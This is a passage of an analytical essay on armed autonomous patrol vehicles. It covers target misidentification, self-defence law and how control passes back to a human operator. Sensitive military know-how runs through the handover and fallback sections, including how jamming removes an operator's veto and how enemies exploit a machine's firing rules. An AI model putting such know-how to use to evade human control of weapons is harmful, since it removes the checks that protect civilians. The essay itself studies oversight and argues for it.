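Trabucco and Heller reply that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. Real soldiers are tired, hot, frightened and short of time, and each of these makes them worse at identifying targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. Trabucco and Heller also write, citing a 2018 study by Larry Lewis, that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The figure presumably covers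 only casualties caused by American or allied forces, since it can hardly include the victims of insurgents' bombs.

The most telling evidence is a single incident in Afghanistan. American soldiers saw people cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where Americans had been attacked before. The soldiers expected an enemy and mistook the sickles for guns. They also mistook the women for men, because the women had removed their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one person and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen.

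Experiments by Witt and Brockmole (2012), described by Trabucco and Heller, suggest how such a mistake can happen. People holding guns were more likely to classify objects held by others as guns. A machine does not have this tendency. It also has no life to protect, so its owners can let it wait and look again where a frightened soldier would shoot, provided they are willing to lose the vehicle.

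This is a good argument against treating soldiers as the gold standard, but weaker evidence that a machine would have spared the girls. Image classifiers make the same kind of error as mistaking a sickle for a gun. Trabucco and Heller say that an expectation of finding the enemy will not lead a machine to classify people as fighters, but engineers can build that expectation in without meaning to. If most of the training images of people in fields show fighters, the software will tend to label people in fields as fighters. Trabucco and Heller call their own comparison impressionistic and say that nobody has compared soldiers and machines systematically. Until somebody tests both on the same scenes with the same time limits, the evidence cannot settle the dispute.

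The philosopher Nathan Wood answers Winter and other critics on different grounds. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), he argues that the rule of distinction applies to attacks, not weapons, since a bomb cannot distinguish between people at all. He imagines an enemy headquarters with up to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone, while an armed drone would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the commander may use the drone, and normally must, because he is attacking the headquarters either way and the drone would kill fewer civilians.

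The example, if one accepts it, depends on the headquarters being a lawful target. The commander had that target before he launched anything, and he could weigh the expected mistakes against the value of destroying it. The commander of the depot patrol has no target when the vehicle leaves. If the vehicle takes the man in contact A for a gunman and attacks, he is its only target. If he was carrying a mop, the vehicle has attacked no lawful target, and there is no military value to weigh against the mistake.

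### The people who are hardest to classify

Some civilians take a direct part in hostilities without carrying a weapon. Wood lists lookouts and people who call in mortar fire by mobile phone, carry supplies to fighting units, or lay bombs. A lookout phoning a mortar crew looks much like someone making a personal call. The law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Wood says a conservative program would do so until it had conclusive evidence. Such a program, like a careful human sentry, would let some of the most dangerous people near the depot go by.

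Some harmless people really are armed. In a civil war, civilians may carry the same rifles as the fighters, to guard a flock or a house. Suppose that 50 of the 995 harmless people on the route have rifles, and that all 5 attackers carry theirs openly. A perfect rifle detector would raise 55 alarms, and only 9% of them would be for attackers. Better recognition of rifles cannot help here. Wood proposes holding fire until someone acts violently. He thinks that a machine can judge whether a person is armed and whether he is pointing the weapon at anyone, and he regards both as problems of object recognition. That is plausible at close range and in good light, though to know whom a man is aiming at, the machine must also know who is standing behind the vehicle.

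A friendly patrol looks hostile because its members are armed, alert and trying not to be seen. Young and Kott propose connecting robots to the systems that armies use to track their own troops. A signal from a soldier's transmitter is good evidence that he is a friend. The absence of a signal proves little, because the battery may be flat, the enemy may be jamming the signal, or the person may belong to a local militia that never received transmitters. If designers make robots treat anyone without a signal as an enemy, they will repeat the friendly-fire problem of 1991.

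Attackers must also spare anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. Wood stresses the word "clearly". The accepted signals can be seen or heard, so nobody has to guess what the person is thinking. He drops his weapon and raises his hands, shows a white flag, or calls out. Trabucco and Heller agree that recognising such signals does not require sensitivity to context. Wood took the opposite view in a 2021 article with Steven Umbrello, which Trabucco and Heller criticise. He now writes that machines can recognise the signals reliably and that some already do. His evidence for existing machines is two 2015 reports about the claimed abilities of South Korean sentry guns, which is weak evidence that a patrol vehicle could do the same.

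Signs of surrender can also be incomplete or hard to read. A man with a broken arm may be able to raise only one hand, and a thermal camera may not show that a cloth is white. One man in a group may surrender while the man beside him keeps firing. When two Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian robots, a human pilot was watching and could resolve ambiguities like these.

Wounds are harder to judge than gestures, because the injured person may be unable to signal anything. IHL protects someone who is unconscious, or so badly hurt that he cannot defend himself, as long as he neither fights nor tries to escape. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) gives an idea of how well robots can recognise wounds. Its robots look for casualties and assess them so that they can be helped, in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research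 agency, where nobody shoots at the robots. The team's general image models had difficulty classifying severe bleeding reliably, so the team trained a separate classifier for it. For its own training images, the team used actors and manikins with simulated wounds, about 50 at first and later about 500.

Wood points out that a badly wounded soldier who goes on fighting remains a lawful target, so the machine has to judge whether a man can still fight, which even a perfect wound detector could not establish. Wood also argues that the standard varies with what an attacker can know. A pilot passing at speed cannot see who is incapacitated, but infantry clearing a trench often can, so they must meet a higher standard. The depot vehicle moves slowly, carries good cameras and may be a few dozen metres away, so its commander's situation is closer to the infantry's than the pilot's. Unlike a weapon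 that destroys itself on impact, a patrol vehicle can fire again at a man it has just wounded, so it would have to establish before each further burst whether he can still fight.

### The man with the long object

In contact A, the vehicle will almost certainly detect the man at 100 m and can probably follow him across open ground. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example flags him. Before the flag, the odds that he was hostile were 1 to 199. The classifier flags 95% of hostile people and 2% of harmless ones, so the flag multiplies those odds by 47.5, to about 1 to 4. This is the same 19% probability as in the earlier example.

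At a normal walking pace, the man needs about 70 seconds to reach the vehicle, so it has time to find out more. It could switch on a light, move to see the object from the side, or order him through a loudspeaker to stop. Suppose it gives the order and he keeps walking. An attacker might well do that, but so might a man who is deaf or frightened or does not know the language. Suppose also that four in five attackers and one in five harmless people would keep walking, and that this is unrelated to what triggered the flag. The probability that he is hostile then rises to 49%, which is still too low for a commander to let a sentry shoot him.

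A clear side view might show that the man is carrying a rifle. He could then be a fighter, a shepherd or a soldier walking back to the depot without his transmitter, and the local facts needed to tell which are mostly known only to other people. The flag gives the vehicle good reason to stop, keep watching and call someone who may know those facts. Recognition alone does not give it adequate reason to fire, although this may change under the rules of self-defence if he aims the rifle at the vehicle.

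## When a robot may fire to defend itself or others

If the man in contact A aims his rifle at a human sentry, most armies will let the sentry shoot him. It is less clear that anyone should shoot him for aiming at a machine. The word "self-defence" is also ambiguous, because people apply it to a state that uses force after an attack, to a soldier or unit acting under standing orders, and more loosely to anyone who shoots back during a war.

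### A state, a unit and a soldier at war

Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself against an "armed attack". Governments exercise this right, and it has little bearing on the depot vehicle, which patrols in a war that has already begun. It would matter more on a peaceful border. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* questions whether destroying an uncrewed machine is an armed attack, since the *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* cases rejected the view that every unlawful use of force is one. A state whose patrol robot came under fire from across the border might therefore have no right to respond with force, even if the attack was unlawful.

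Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, finds no legal reason to rule out in advance a state's use of autonomous weapons in self-defence. She would not have states use them for anticipatory strikes, which are made before the other side has attacked, because the concept is vague and the weapons are unpredictable.

Soldiers and units get their right of self-defence from rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a force may fight. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, these rules combine national policy, the needs of the mission and the law. The standing rules of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff give unit commanders an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Opinio Juris' *Guest Post* (2014) notes that superiors can hold a commander to account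 for failing to act. Australian doctrine, by contrast, explicitly does not treat unit self-defence as an inherent right and allows for orders that modify it, according to a paper published by the Royal Australian Navy.

The American rule does not settle whether force is allowed when only a machine is in danger. If an anti-aircraft battery's fire-control radar illuminates a piloted aircraft, the pilot may have the right to destroy the radar. Lin (2016), in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, asks whether the operator of an armed drone would have the same authority, and says he has no opinion on the answer. In a war the question hardly matters, because the enemy's radar is a military target the operator may attack anyway. In peacetime, though, the operator might kill the radar's crew to protect a piece of equipment.

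In war, the rule of distinction lets soldiers attack an enemy fighter because of who he is, even when he is threatening nobody, so they do not need a right of self-defence to shoot him. In the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), the US officers John Cherry and Michael Rizzotti note that the Geneva Conventions hardly mention individual self-defence, except for medical personnel. They complain that American troops have come to believe they need this right and may hesitate to fire at lawful targets. For example, a man who has just left a firefight no longer threatens anyone, so self-defence would not justify shooting him, but the law of war may still allow it.

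That hesitation could be an advantage in a machine. Cherry and Rizzotti accept that a commander may restrict fire for policy reasons, as long as nobody mistakes the restriction for law. The commander of the depot patrol could tell the vehicle to fire only at someone who is attacking at that moment. This would rule out some lawful targets but lead to fewer mistakes.

### Firing second is still an attack

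A defensive shot must still comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Article 49 of the First Additional Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* describes this wording as clear and concise, and the ICRC says the definition applies in whatever territory the fighting takes place.

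So the family in the farmhouse has the same protection whether the vehicle or the rifleman fires first. When a manufacturer advertises a robot that "only defends itself", a legal reviewer must still find out whom it will hit, because the claim only describes when it will shoot.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

A hostile act is an attack under way, and hostile intent is the threat of an imminent one. In 2007 the coalition in Iraq gave more than 150,000 troops a card that permitted them to engage people who were committing hostile acts or showing hostile intent. The rule could be that short because soldiers could fill in what it left out. An engineer turning it into software would find hostile acts difficult to specify and hostile intent much harder.

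A hostile act leaves physical traces, such as a muzzle flash, the crack of a bullet or a dent in the armour. The robot can still misread them, since a farmer may be shooting at a fox and wedding guests sometimes fire into the air, but it is interpreting something that has already happened. To identify hostile intent, it has to predict what somebody will do next. People seldom give as clear a signal as a fire-control radar does, and the closest equivalent is aiming a rifle.

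Cherry and Rizzotti discuss a car speeding towards a military checkpoint. They think a reasonable soldier could conclude that the driver means to kill, and that shooting him would not break the law of war even if the soldier was wrong, provided the mistake was honest and reasonable. A machine could measure the car's speed better than any soldier, but it would be less able to weigh other explanations, such as failed brakes or a passenger in labour, which a measurement of speed does not rule out. Engineers also cannot simply replace "imminent" with a number of seconds. US Marine Corps training material teaches that imminent does not necessarily mean immediate.

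National law affects how much certainty an army will demand. The First Additional Protocol requires that a person whose status is in doubt be treated as a civilian. The United States does not accept this rule as customary law and asks instead for a good-faith conclusion based on the information available. An American patrol vehicle could therefore be set to fire with less certainty than one belonging to a state bound by the protocol.

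European countries mostly base self-defence on domestic law, which gives their soldiers less freedom to act on ambiguous threats. Gaston (2017) quotes a British soldier who said this creates "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". That risk is a strong argument for letting soldiers act on hostile intent, but it does not apply to a vehicle with nobody inside. Gaston's other objection, that a narrow right of self-defence makes it harder to protect civilians, still applies.

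### A machine can afford to wait

Arkin argues in his UNODA paper that robots may eventually behave better than soldiers because a robot does not have to protect itself when a target's identity is uncertain. Its designers can give self-preservation a low priority or leave it out, and its owners can sacrifice it. So the depot vehicle can wait, warn a stranger, drive off or accept being hit.

Let p be the probability that the man is about to attack, D the harm his attack would do, and L the harm of killing an innocent person. The expected harm is pD if the robot holds fire and (1 − p)L if it fires, so firing does less expected harm only if p is greater than L / (L + D). If the man threatens one soldier, D equals L and the threshold is 50%. If he threatens only a vehicle, and we value it at a hundredth of a life, the threshold is 99%. The man who ignored the loudspeaker, at 49%, would be just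 below the threshold if he threatened the soldier and far below it if he threatened only the vehicle.

This calculation gives no weight to an attacker's life, assumes that shooting always works, and ignores milder responses. It isn't a legal test, but it shows that Arkin's argument depends on D being small, which is true only when the machine is the only thing at risk.

Arkin also designed a prototype "ethical governor" to keep a robot within the law. It would block any attack that broke a prohibition, and allow others only if a human commander had obliged the robot to attack. On an unsupervised patrol, the commander would have to impose that obligation before departure, for contacts he could not foresee. Arkin wrote in 2017 that such research was still basic and probably a decade or two from use in battle.

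### What the Edinburgh paper covers

The most detailed proposal for a robot's self-defence is in Retter (2024), *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield carry small arms*. It covers only medical robots that carry the wounded to safety, not armed patrols. The Geneva Conventions protect medical personnel from attack and let them carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Retter would extend this to robots that decide for themselves when to use force. She accepts that a robot has no interest in its own survival, but argues that it should be able to defend itself because a destroyed robot cannot evacuate more casualties.

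Retter wants such a robot to require a high degree of certainty that it faces an unlawful attack. It could wait until somebody shot at it, and it could place itself between the gunman and the patient. It should be able to speak to people and use non-lethal means, with lethal force as the last resort. She would not arm it unless its sensors could reliably distinguish an attack from an attempt to capture it, because medical personnel may not use force to resist capture.

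Much of this suits the depot vehicle, which can also survive some hits and issue warnings through a loudspeaker, but the legal basis does not apply. A medical robot defends itself against people who have no right to attack it. An enemy soldier may lawfully shoot at an armed patrol vehicle, and the vehicle's side may lawfully shoot at him. A medical robot can also lose its protection from attack if it misuses its gun. The depot vehicle has no such protection, so its commander has less reason to adopt Retter's threshold unless his own rules require it.

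### When waiting costs more than a vehicle

The vehicle may be the only defence for soldiers asleep in the depot. If an attack would kill ten of them, D becomes ten times L and the threshold in the calculation falls to about 9%. No responsible commander would permit fire at a stranger on those odds, and in most armies the law would forbid it. But the figure shows how strongly the need to protect others weighs against Arkin's restraint. The American rules also weigh against it, since unit self-defence includes defending other US forces nearby. It is usually best to reduce the harm by other means. An alarm that wakes the ten soldiers and sends them to shelter gives them much of the protection a shot would, without harming the man if he turns out to be a shepherd.

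An enemy might also capture the vehicle, along with its machine gun, ammunition and recordings of the depot's defences, and could later use the gun to kill someone. But the vehicle could lock the weapon, erase its data and call for help before anyone got the gun off its mount. Even if the law of war would allow the vehicle to shoot him as an enemy fighter, a man trying to remove the gun with a spanner is a much less immediate danger than a man with a rifle.

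The objection hardest to answer is that enemies will learn to exploit a machine that never shoots first. They could walk up to it unarmed, throw a blanket over its cameras and bring the weapons afterwards. After a few such nights, the patrol would be worthless as a guard. But a vehicle that fires on signs of hostile intent can be exploited in a nastier way. Someone could send a boy towards it with a stick, film it shooting him and publish the footage. A commander should prefer to risk losing vehicles, and he can limit the losses by keeping soldiers close enough to respond. If he has no soldiers to send, Arkin's restraint will lose him more vehicles, and he should ask whether an unsupervised machine should be guarding the place at all.

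### Drones are easier than people

Most weapons that already fire by themselves in defence fire at objects. Kleczkowska lists ship-based and ground-based systems that shoot at missiles, rockets, mortar rounds, aircraft and drones, including Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. Some national policies exempt such defensive systems. US officials have been widening the authority of people who defend against drones. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that base commanders would have more flexibility to deal with them.

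Firing at a drone raises fewer problems than firing at a person, because a drone can't surrender, has no family beside it and can't be a civilian whose rake is mistaken for a weapon. Its purpose is also clearer, since few harmless drones fly straight at an armed vehicle. If the vehicle fires by mistake, it has probably destroyed a civilian's camera drone. That can still be unlawful, because the principle of distinction also protects civilian property, but it is a far less serious wrong than killing the owner.

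"Defence against objects" is a safe description only if the machine can detect that the object is empty. Kleczkowska's list also includes systems for use against high-speed boats, which usually have people in them. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. UNODA's paper cites the case as an example of people under stress fitting new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks that engineers can build robots without this weakness, but a robot could still mistake an aircraft full of people for an incoming threat, as the crew did.

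### Peacekeeping and policing

Outside the fighting in an armed conflict, human rights law sets a much stricter test. The UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) essentially restrict firearms to situations where someone faces death or serious injury, and allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers must normally identify themselves and give a warning first. The law also protects the suspect's life, so police cannot shoot someone simply because he is dangerous if they could safely arrest him.

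A robot has no life to protect, so under this test a police robot may never kill to save itself, even if a man is breaking it with a hammer. It could use lethal force, if at all, only to save a person, and only if it judged that nothing milder would work. Peacekeepers generally start from the same test, but their mandate may allow them to use force to protect civilians, and the law of war can apply if they are drawn into the conflict.

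The stricter test can apply to a single encounter during a war. As Cherry and Rizzotti explain, soldiers in occupied territory who face a criminal attack unrelated to the conflict act under law enforcement rules. Villagers who climb the depot fence to steal diesel to sell are thieves, but a vehicle that fires at every intruder would treat them as enemy fighters.

### The choices in contacts B and C

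The table lists the vehicle's possible responses from mildest to most severe. The law of war does not generally require soldiers to try milder responses first against an enemy fighter, but a commander can require a machine to do so.

| Response | Contact B: the drone | Contact C: rifle fire from the farmhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Watch and record | Confirms what it is, but uses up seconds | May show which window the shots come from, and who else is inside |
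| Alert the depot and call an operator | Gives soldiers a chance to take cover | May reach someone who knows who lives there |
| Move away or behind cover | Fleeing at 5 m/s adds only 3 seconds | Probably ends the danger to the vehicle, but may lose sight of the rifleman |
| Warn by light or loudspeaker | No use, as nobody is aboard | May persuade the rifleman to stop or the family to lie down |
| Use smoke or jamming | May spoil the drone's aim or cut its radio link | Smoke hides the vehicle, and also the house |
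| Fire at an object | Destroys the drone, but bullets and wreckage fall somewhere | The only object to hit is a house with people in it |
| Fire at a person | Does not arise | The rifleman is a lawful target, but the family may be beside him |
| Use heavy fire on the building | Does not arise | Could kill everyone inside |

In contact B there is a good case for letting the vehicle fire without waiting for anyone. If it takes 4 seconds to recognise the drone, the drone will be 200 m away by then and will reach the vehicle in another 8 seconds. The vehicle should also raise the alarm and start moving at once, since neither delays the gun. The commander can reduce the danger to the village by marking beforehand the directions in which the gun may not fire, but this means accepting that a drone coming over the rooftops will probably destroy the vehicle.

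Contact C begins with a hostile act, so the rifleman's purpose is clearer than that of the man in contact A. But there is less reason to shoot back, because the bullets are hitting a machine that can drive behind a wall and report. Returning fire would put a family at risk to save equipment. The vehicle can leave and so avoid the proportionality question of whether the expected harm to the family would be excessive. The situation changes if soldiers come out of the depot and the rifleman starts shooting at them. Their lives then have to be weighed against the family's, and by that time the vehicle should have contacted a person who can make that decision.

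## How control can pass back to an operator when contact begins

When the rifleman in contact C opens fire, the depot vehicle's operator may be on an unrelated phone call. A handover, in which the machine passes supervision or control to him, takes six steps. Something has to trigger it, an alert has to reach him, the radio link has to work, he needs a picture of the scene, he has to decide, and his command has to take effect in time. If each step independently succeeded 95% of the time, the handover would succeed only 74% of the time. In practice, steps would fail together, because one jammer can block the alert, the picture and the command.

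The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on civilian robotics, lists three things a person needs to supervise an autonomous system effectively: continuous situation awareness (a grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next), enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, which for a distant machine means a permanent communication link. An operator who is busy elsewhere lacks situation awareness for most of the night, so the handover has to give him the understanding of the scene that a continuous supervisor would already have.

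### What starts the handover

The most convenient trigger for a handover is an alert from the machine when it estimates that contact is likely. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO, describes a version in which the machine only identifies morally sensitive decisions and leaves them to a person. The operator can do other work all night and attend only when needed.

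The weakness of letting the machine decide when to call the operator is that it has to recognise the situations it cannot handle. Engineers can make it call whenever its classifier's confidence is low, which helps with blurred images. But the classifier can also give a wrong label with high confidence. If an attacker hides his rifle under a coat, the classifier may label him a farmer, and the machine will not call the operator.

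A cruder trigger avoids some of this, because detecting a person is much easier than recognising an enemy. The vehicle could call the operator whenever any person comes within 150 m, it detects a shot, or a camera goes dark. The drawback is that it would call far more often. If it meets 1,000 people in four weeks, it will call about 36 times a night, compared with about 25 times in the whole four weeks if it calls only when the classifier from the earlier example flags someone.

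The ICRC suggests a different safeguard, in which the system always alerts the operator before it starts an attack and leaves him enough time to intervene or authorise it. The vehicle's software can always register that it is about to fire, even if it has not recognised that it has misread the scene. This protects the man with the rake, because the system would alert the operator before mistakenly firing at him. It does not help against the attacker in the coat, and the alert may come late in the encounter.

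A person who monitors throughout might notice that attacker, and would already know the scene when the fighting started. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a surveillance drone that flies by itself until the person watching sees civilians and takes over. They also point out that acting as a failsafe is dull and time-consuming. At the depot, the vehicle would never be off the loop, so the army would still need someone to watch it, even though it would no longer need a driver.

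Control can also pass to the operator at fixed places or phases. The Lava regiment's operator did this when he took over the supply robot just before some dense vegetation. On the depot route, the commander could require an operator to take over for the 1.5 km that run past the village. At 2 m/s the whole circuit takes 100 minutes and the village stretch takes 12.5, so the operator knows when to be at his desk. If he is not there, the vehicle can stop at the boundary. This kind of handover does not depend on recognising a threat. The drawback is that an enemy can attack on the other 10.5 km, and after watching for a few nights he may work out where no operator is in control.

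A patrol like this one should combine these triggers. The operator always takes control in the village, where civilians are most likely. On the rest of the route, the software must call him before it fires at a person, and he can look in at any time. Outside the village, an attacker whom the software mistakes for a farmer may still get through, and the commander has to accept that risk.

The armed sentry gun, which the ICRC says some countries also mount on vehicles, is the nearest thing to a fielded patrol robot whose operator returns at contact. It uses the simplest form of the compulsory call, since a person has to authorise its shots. But the design is not evidence of how well operators answer when they have been doing something else.

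### The alert and the picture

An alert that states what the vehicle has found and what it will do next is better than a bare alarm, because "person at 100 m, holding fire" and "person at 100 m, firing in ten seconds" call for very different reactions. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires an interface that clearly indicates which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. The vehicle should also require the operator to acknowledge the alert, and call a second person if the operator doesn't respond.

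It is less clear that the alert should include the classifier's label. If the screen shows the label "rifle" before the image of the man, the operator may see a rifle too. Showing the image first gives the operator a chance to form his own view, but takes a few seconds longer. That delay is acceptable in contact A, where the man needs 70 seconds to reach the vehicle, but not in contact B.

An operator who has just joined understands the situation poorly from live video alone. If he joins contact C after the third shot, he sees a dark farmhouse and hears gunfire, but he does not know which window the shots came from or that a woman carried a child indoors a minute earlier. A short replay or a map of what the vehicle had already detected would show him this, but he would have to look away from the live video while events continue.

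Van Diggelen and colleagues studied a related problem with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where they worked with unarmed, dog-like robots. Participants said that not knowing what a robot was doing while it was out of sight weakened their sense of control over it. Some also said that human control should not add to their workload, for example by requiring them to approve many of the robot's actions. This was a small sample in a simulation, but a designer has to address both complaints, and more reports from the robot would keep soldiers better informed while giving them more work.

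An operator who sees the situation clearly can still face a hard decision. The same researchers recount an example from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters were shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knew whether there were civilians inside. The soldiers could destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters themselves, or withdraw. The operator in contact C has roughly the same choices, but withdrawing is easier for him because nobody is in the vehicle.

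### Why the link fails when it is needed

The link may be a direct radio connection or pass through relays. DARPA's OFFSET programme, which from 2017 to 2021 developed ways for small infantry units to direct large groups of robots in cities, tried several arrangements. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by Northrop Grumman's team, describes them. One allowed robots to receive tasks through other robots when they had no direct connection to the command station. Another automatically placed relay robots inside large buildings. A lone vehicle has no other robots to relay its signals, but the army can put up relay masts along a fixed route.

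Designers also have to choose between a link that is always on and one that opens only when the vehicle calls its operator. With a permanent link, a failure shows up early, so the vehicle can turn back before contact. The link also gives the enemy a signal to detect. A vehicle that stays silent until contact is harder to locate, but a broken link will go unnoticed until it is needed.

Jamming makes ordinary measures of reliability misleading, because the enemy chooses when to attack and can jam the link to the operator first. Suppose the link works for 99% of the minutes in a month. If half the attackers bring a working jammer, the operator will be missing from about half the attacks, rather than the one in a hundred that the monthly figure suggests.

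Soldiers defending the depot may cut the link themselves by jamming. An attack drone like the one in contact B may depend on a radio signal, and jamming that signal may also block the vehicle's. The link must also carry more data during the handover, so a weak connection that handled short status reports all night may fail when the operator asks for live video.

Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armies want autonomous machines. The radio link may be too poor for remote control, sometimes because an enemy is interfering with it; events may move too fast; or there may be too many machines for the available operators. Each of these also makes it harder to hand control back to an operator. For example, an army that buys an autonomous vehicle because its radio links fail cannot count on those links for the handover.

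### What the operator takes over

Control can pass back to the operator as a veto, a power of approval, or direct remote control. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the operator responds slowly.

| End state | What the operator does | If he is slow or the link drops | What the link must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto (on the loop) | Stops a shot he thinks is wrong | The vehicle may fire | An alert, a picture and one short command |
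| Approval (in the loop) | Permits a shot | The vehicle holds its fire | The same, with a fresh picture for each approval |
| Remote control | Aims and fires, and perhaps drives | The gun stays silent until the fallback begins | Continuous video and commands, with little delay |

A veto suits contact B, where waiting is dangerous and the target is an object. Approval suits contact A, but it can go out of date. If the operator approves the shot and the man then drops his rifle and raises his hands, the vehicle must not rely on the earlier approval. Approvals should therefore expire within seconds, and the operator also needs a stop button.

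Remote control gives the operator the most say but also the most work. An operator who takes over a moving vehicle in the dark may steer it into a ditch while looking for the rifleman. The ICRC describes an alternative called shared control, in which a person controls the targeting and supervises the machine as it handles movement, as on armed drones. The ICRC considers direct or shared control of targeting the most effective way to deal with unpredictability in autonomous weapons. In contact C, the vehicle could drive itself behind a wall while the operator studied the windows and decided whether anyone should shoot.

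The operator's command still has to take effect. A US safety standard for industrial robots, which the ICRC cites, requires an emergency stop that overrides all other controls, removes power from the moving parts and stays active until someone resets it by hand. A gun needs a similar stop, because if the stop is only one more input to the targeting software, a fault in that software may keep it from working.

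Commands to fire need a different check. In the OFFSET software, an operator could order the swarm to neutralise a threat by drawing a gesture on a map, and the program selected the known threat closest to the gesture. That is convenient in an exercise, but in a farmyard with several people, the operator must be able to see which person the machine has selected before he confirms the order.

### When nobody answers

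The fallback behaviour is what the vehicle does when no operator responds. The vehicle also needs a limit on how long it waits for an answer before starting that behaviour. In contact A, it could wait 20 seconds and still have 50 left to use its loudspeaker or move away. In contact B, if recognising the drone takes 4 seconds, a 20-second limit would expire 12 seconds after the drone had arrived.

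Holding fire is the safest fallback for villagers and the easiest to explain to a legal reviewer. But it may mean losing the vehicle, and an enemy who learns of this fallback can jam the link, walk up to the vehicle and break into it.

Withdrawing can save the vehicle but means losing information. It also requires an automatic return function, which Ukrainian developers were still working on in March 2026. Retreat can also be dangerous. An armed vehicle reversing at speed through a village lane at night is not obviously safer than one that stands still. The ICRC warns that even an immediate stop can do harm, for instance when a self-driving car halts on a busy highway.

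If the radio fails and the vehicle continues within its mission limits, it can still do whatever the commander permitted before departure, which may include firing. This keeps the depot defended, but it also lets an enemy jam the radio to remove the operator's veto, then trigger a shot that a person would have stopped.

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits to end it or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. Scharre (2023) notes that the limit on area is new, since the original 2012 version mentioned only time. That version also had a more specific rule for failed communications, under which a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform could not select and attack targets that no operator had chosen. This rule would not have restrained a vehicle with authority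 to choose its own targets, because it covered only semi-autonomous weapons.

The commander can choose different fallbacks for different kinds of contact. He could let the vehicle fire at drones in the directions he has marked as safe, but not at people, and have it move behind cover when someone shoots at it from a house. If the vehicle can keep a camera on the farmhouse from there, the depot loses less of the information it needs.

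Fallbacks can also change at short notice. The Northrop Grumman team's drones originally landed at the nearest clear spot when their batteries ran low. During the last OFFSET exercise, the team decided to send them to a recovery point instead. It wrote the change and tested it in simulation within two hours, then used it on more than 70 drones the same day. Such quick changes help engineers but complicate legal review, because the reviewer needs to know that a patrol is using the fallback he approved.

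### Jensen and Sharp's case for "reentry"

The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp make the fullest argument for building handovers into autonomous weapons, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* (2022). They expect states to take people out of the loop wherever survival seems to depend on it, and they think this is probably lawful. They also expect rare situations that a data-driven system cannot interpret, so they want "reentry" pathways that let a commander override the weapon in those cases.

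Their example is a Soviet officer whose computer warned of an incoming missile strike and rated its data as highly reliable. He declined to report a strike, and there was none. The case shows why a person's doubts can be useful, but it is a poor match for the depot patrol because the officer was already on duty and reading the warnings when the crisis began. It better supports having someone monitor throughout than calling in someone who was busy elsewhere. It is also a single override that turned out well, and people are less likely to retell those that turned out badly.

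Jensen and Sharp assume that states will have confirmed their autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war, and that they will have built the reentry pathways. If the first assumption holds, an override is needed only in rare cases. A patrol past a village is harder, because nobody can list its contacts beforehand and the operator may be needed at most of them. The second assumption doesn't account for jamming, which is the main practical obstacle.

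Jensen and Sharp then raise three issues. The first is that operators will defer to the machine, distrusting their own judgement when it differs from the machine's, and more so as the machine builds up a good record. Jensen and Sharp want states to stress constantly that stepping in is desirable when circumstances call for it. The second issue is command. They argue that no responsible commander wants a weapon he cannot at least "turn off", and that reentry preserves the relationship between superior and subordinate on which command responsibility rests. The third is accountability for an override that proves wrong. They would penalise only interventions that the circumstances did not justify.

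The first and last of these issues conflict. An operator who is told to overcome his deference to the machine, and also that he may be held responsible for a bad override, has a reason not to intervene. Excusing justified mistakes reduces that problem, but an operator with ten seconds to decide may not trust investigators to agree that his mistake was justified.

### When stepping in makes things worse

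Jensen and Sharp accept that a person who overrides a weapon may produce a worse result than the weapon would have, including an unlawful one. The ICRC, which wants much more human control than they do, also says that interrupting a machine of any kind immediately can be more dangerous than waiting, and that switching from autopilot to manual flying can be catastrophic if the pilot does not understand the aircraft's situation. In contact B, an operator who presses stop because he has not yet seen the drone leaves the vehicle defenceless for the last few seconds.

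DARPA's swarm exercises seem a good source of evidence on how often control passes back to an operator. In the final one, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, two teams together fielded more than 300 air and ground robots, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). Northrop Grumman's team brought 274 and wanted to find out whether one operator could command more than 150. The operator gave the orders, while the team's swarm commander used the control software only to follow events. With that many robots, an operator mostly assigns tasks to groups and has little attention to spare for one robot's encounter with one person.

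Intervening with one machine can also affect the others. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) examines how vehicles in a large swarm blocked each other and failed to complete their tasks. An operator who halts one robot to examine a doubtful contact could plausibly cause similar blockage, though this would not be a problem for a single vehicle on a depot road.

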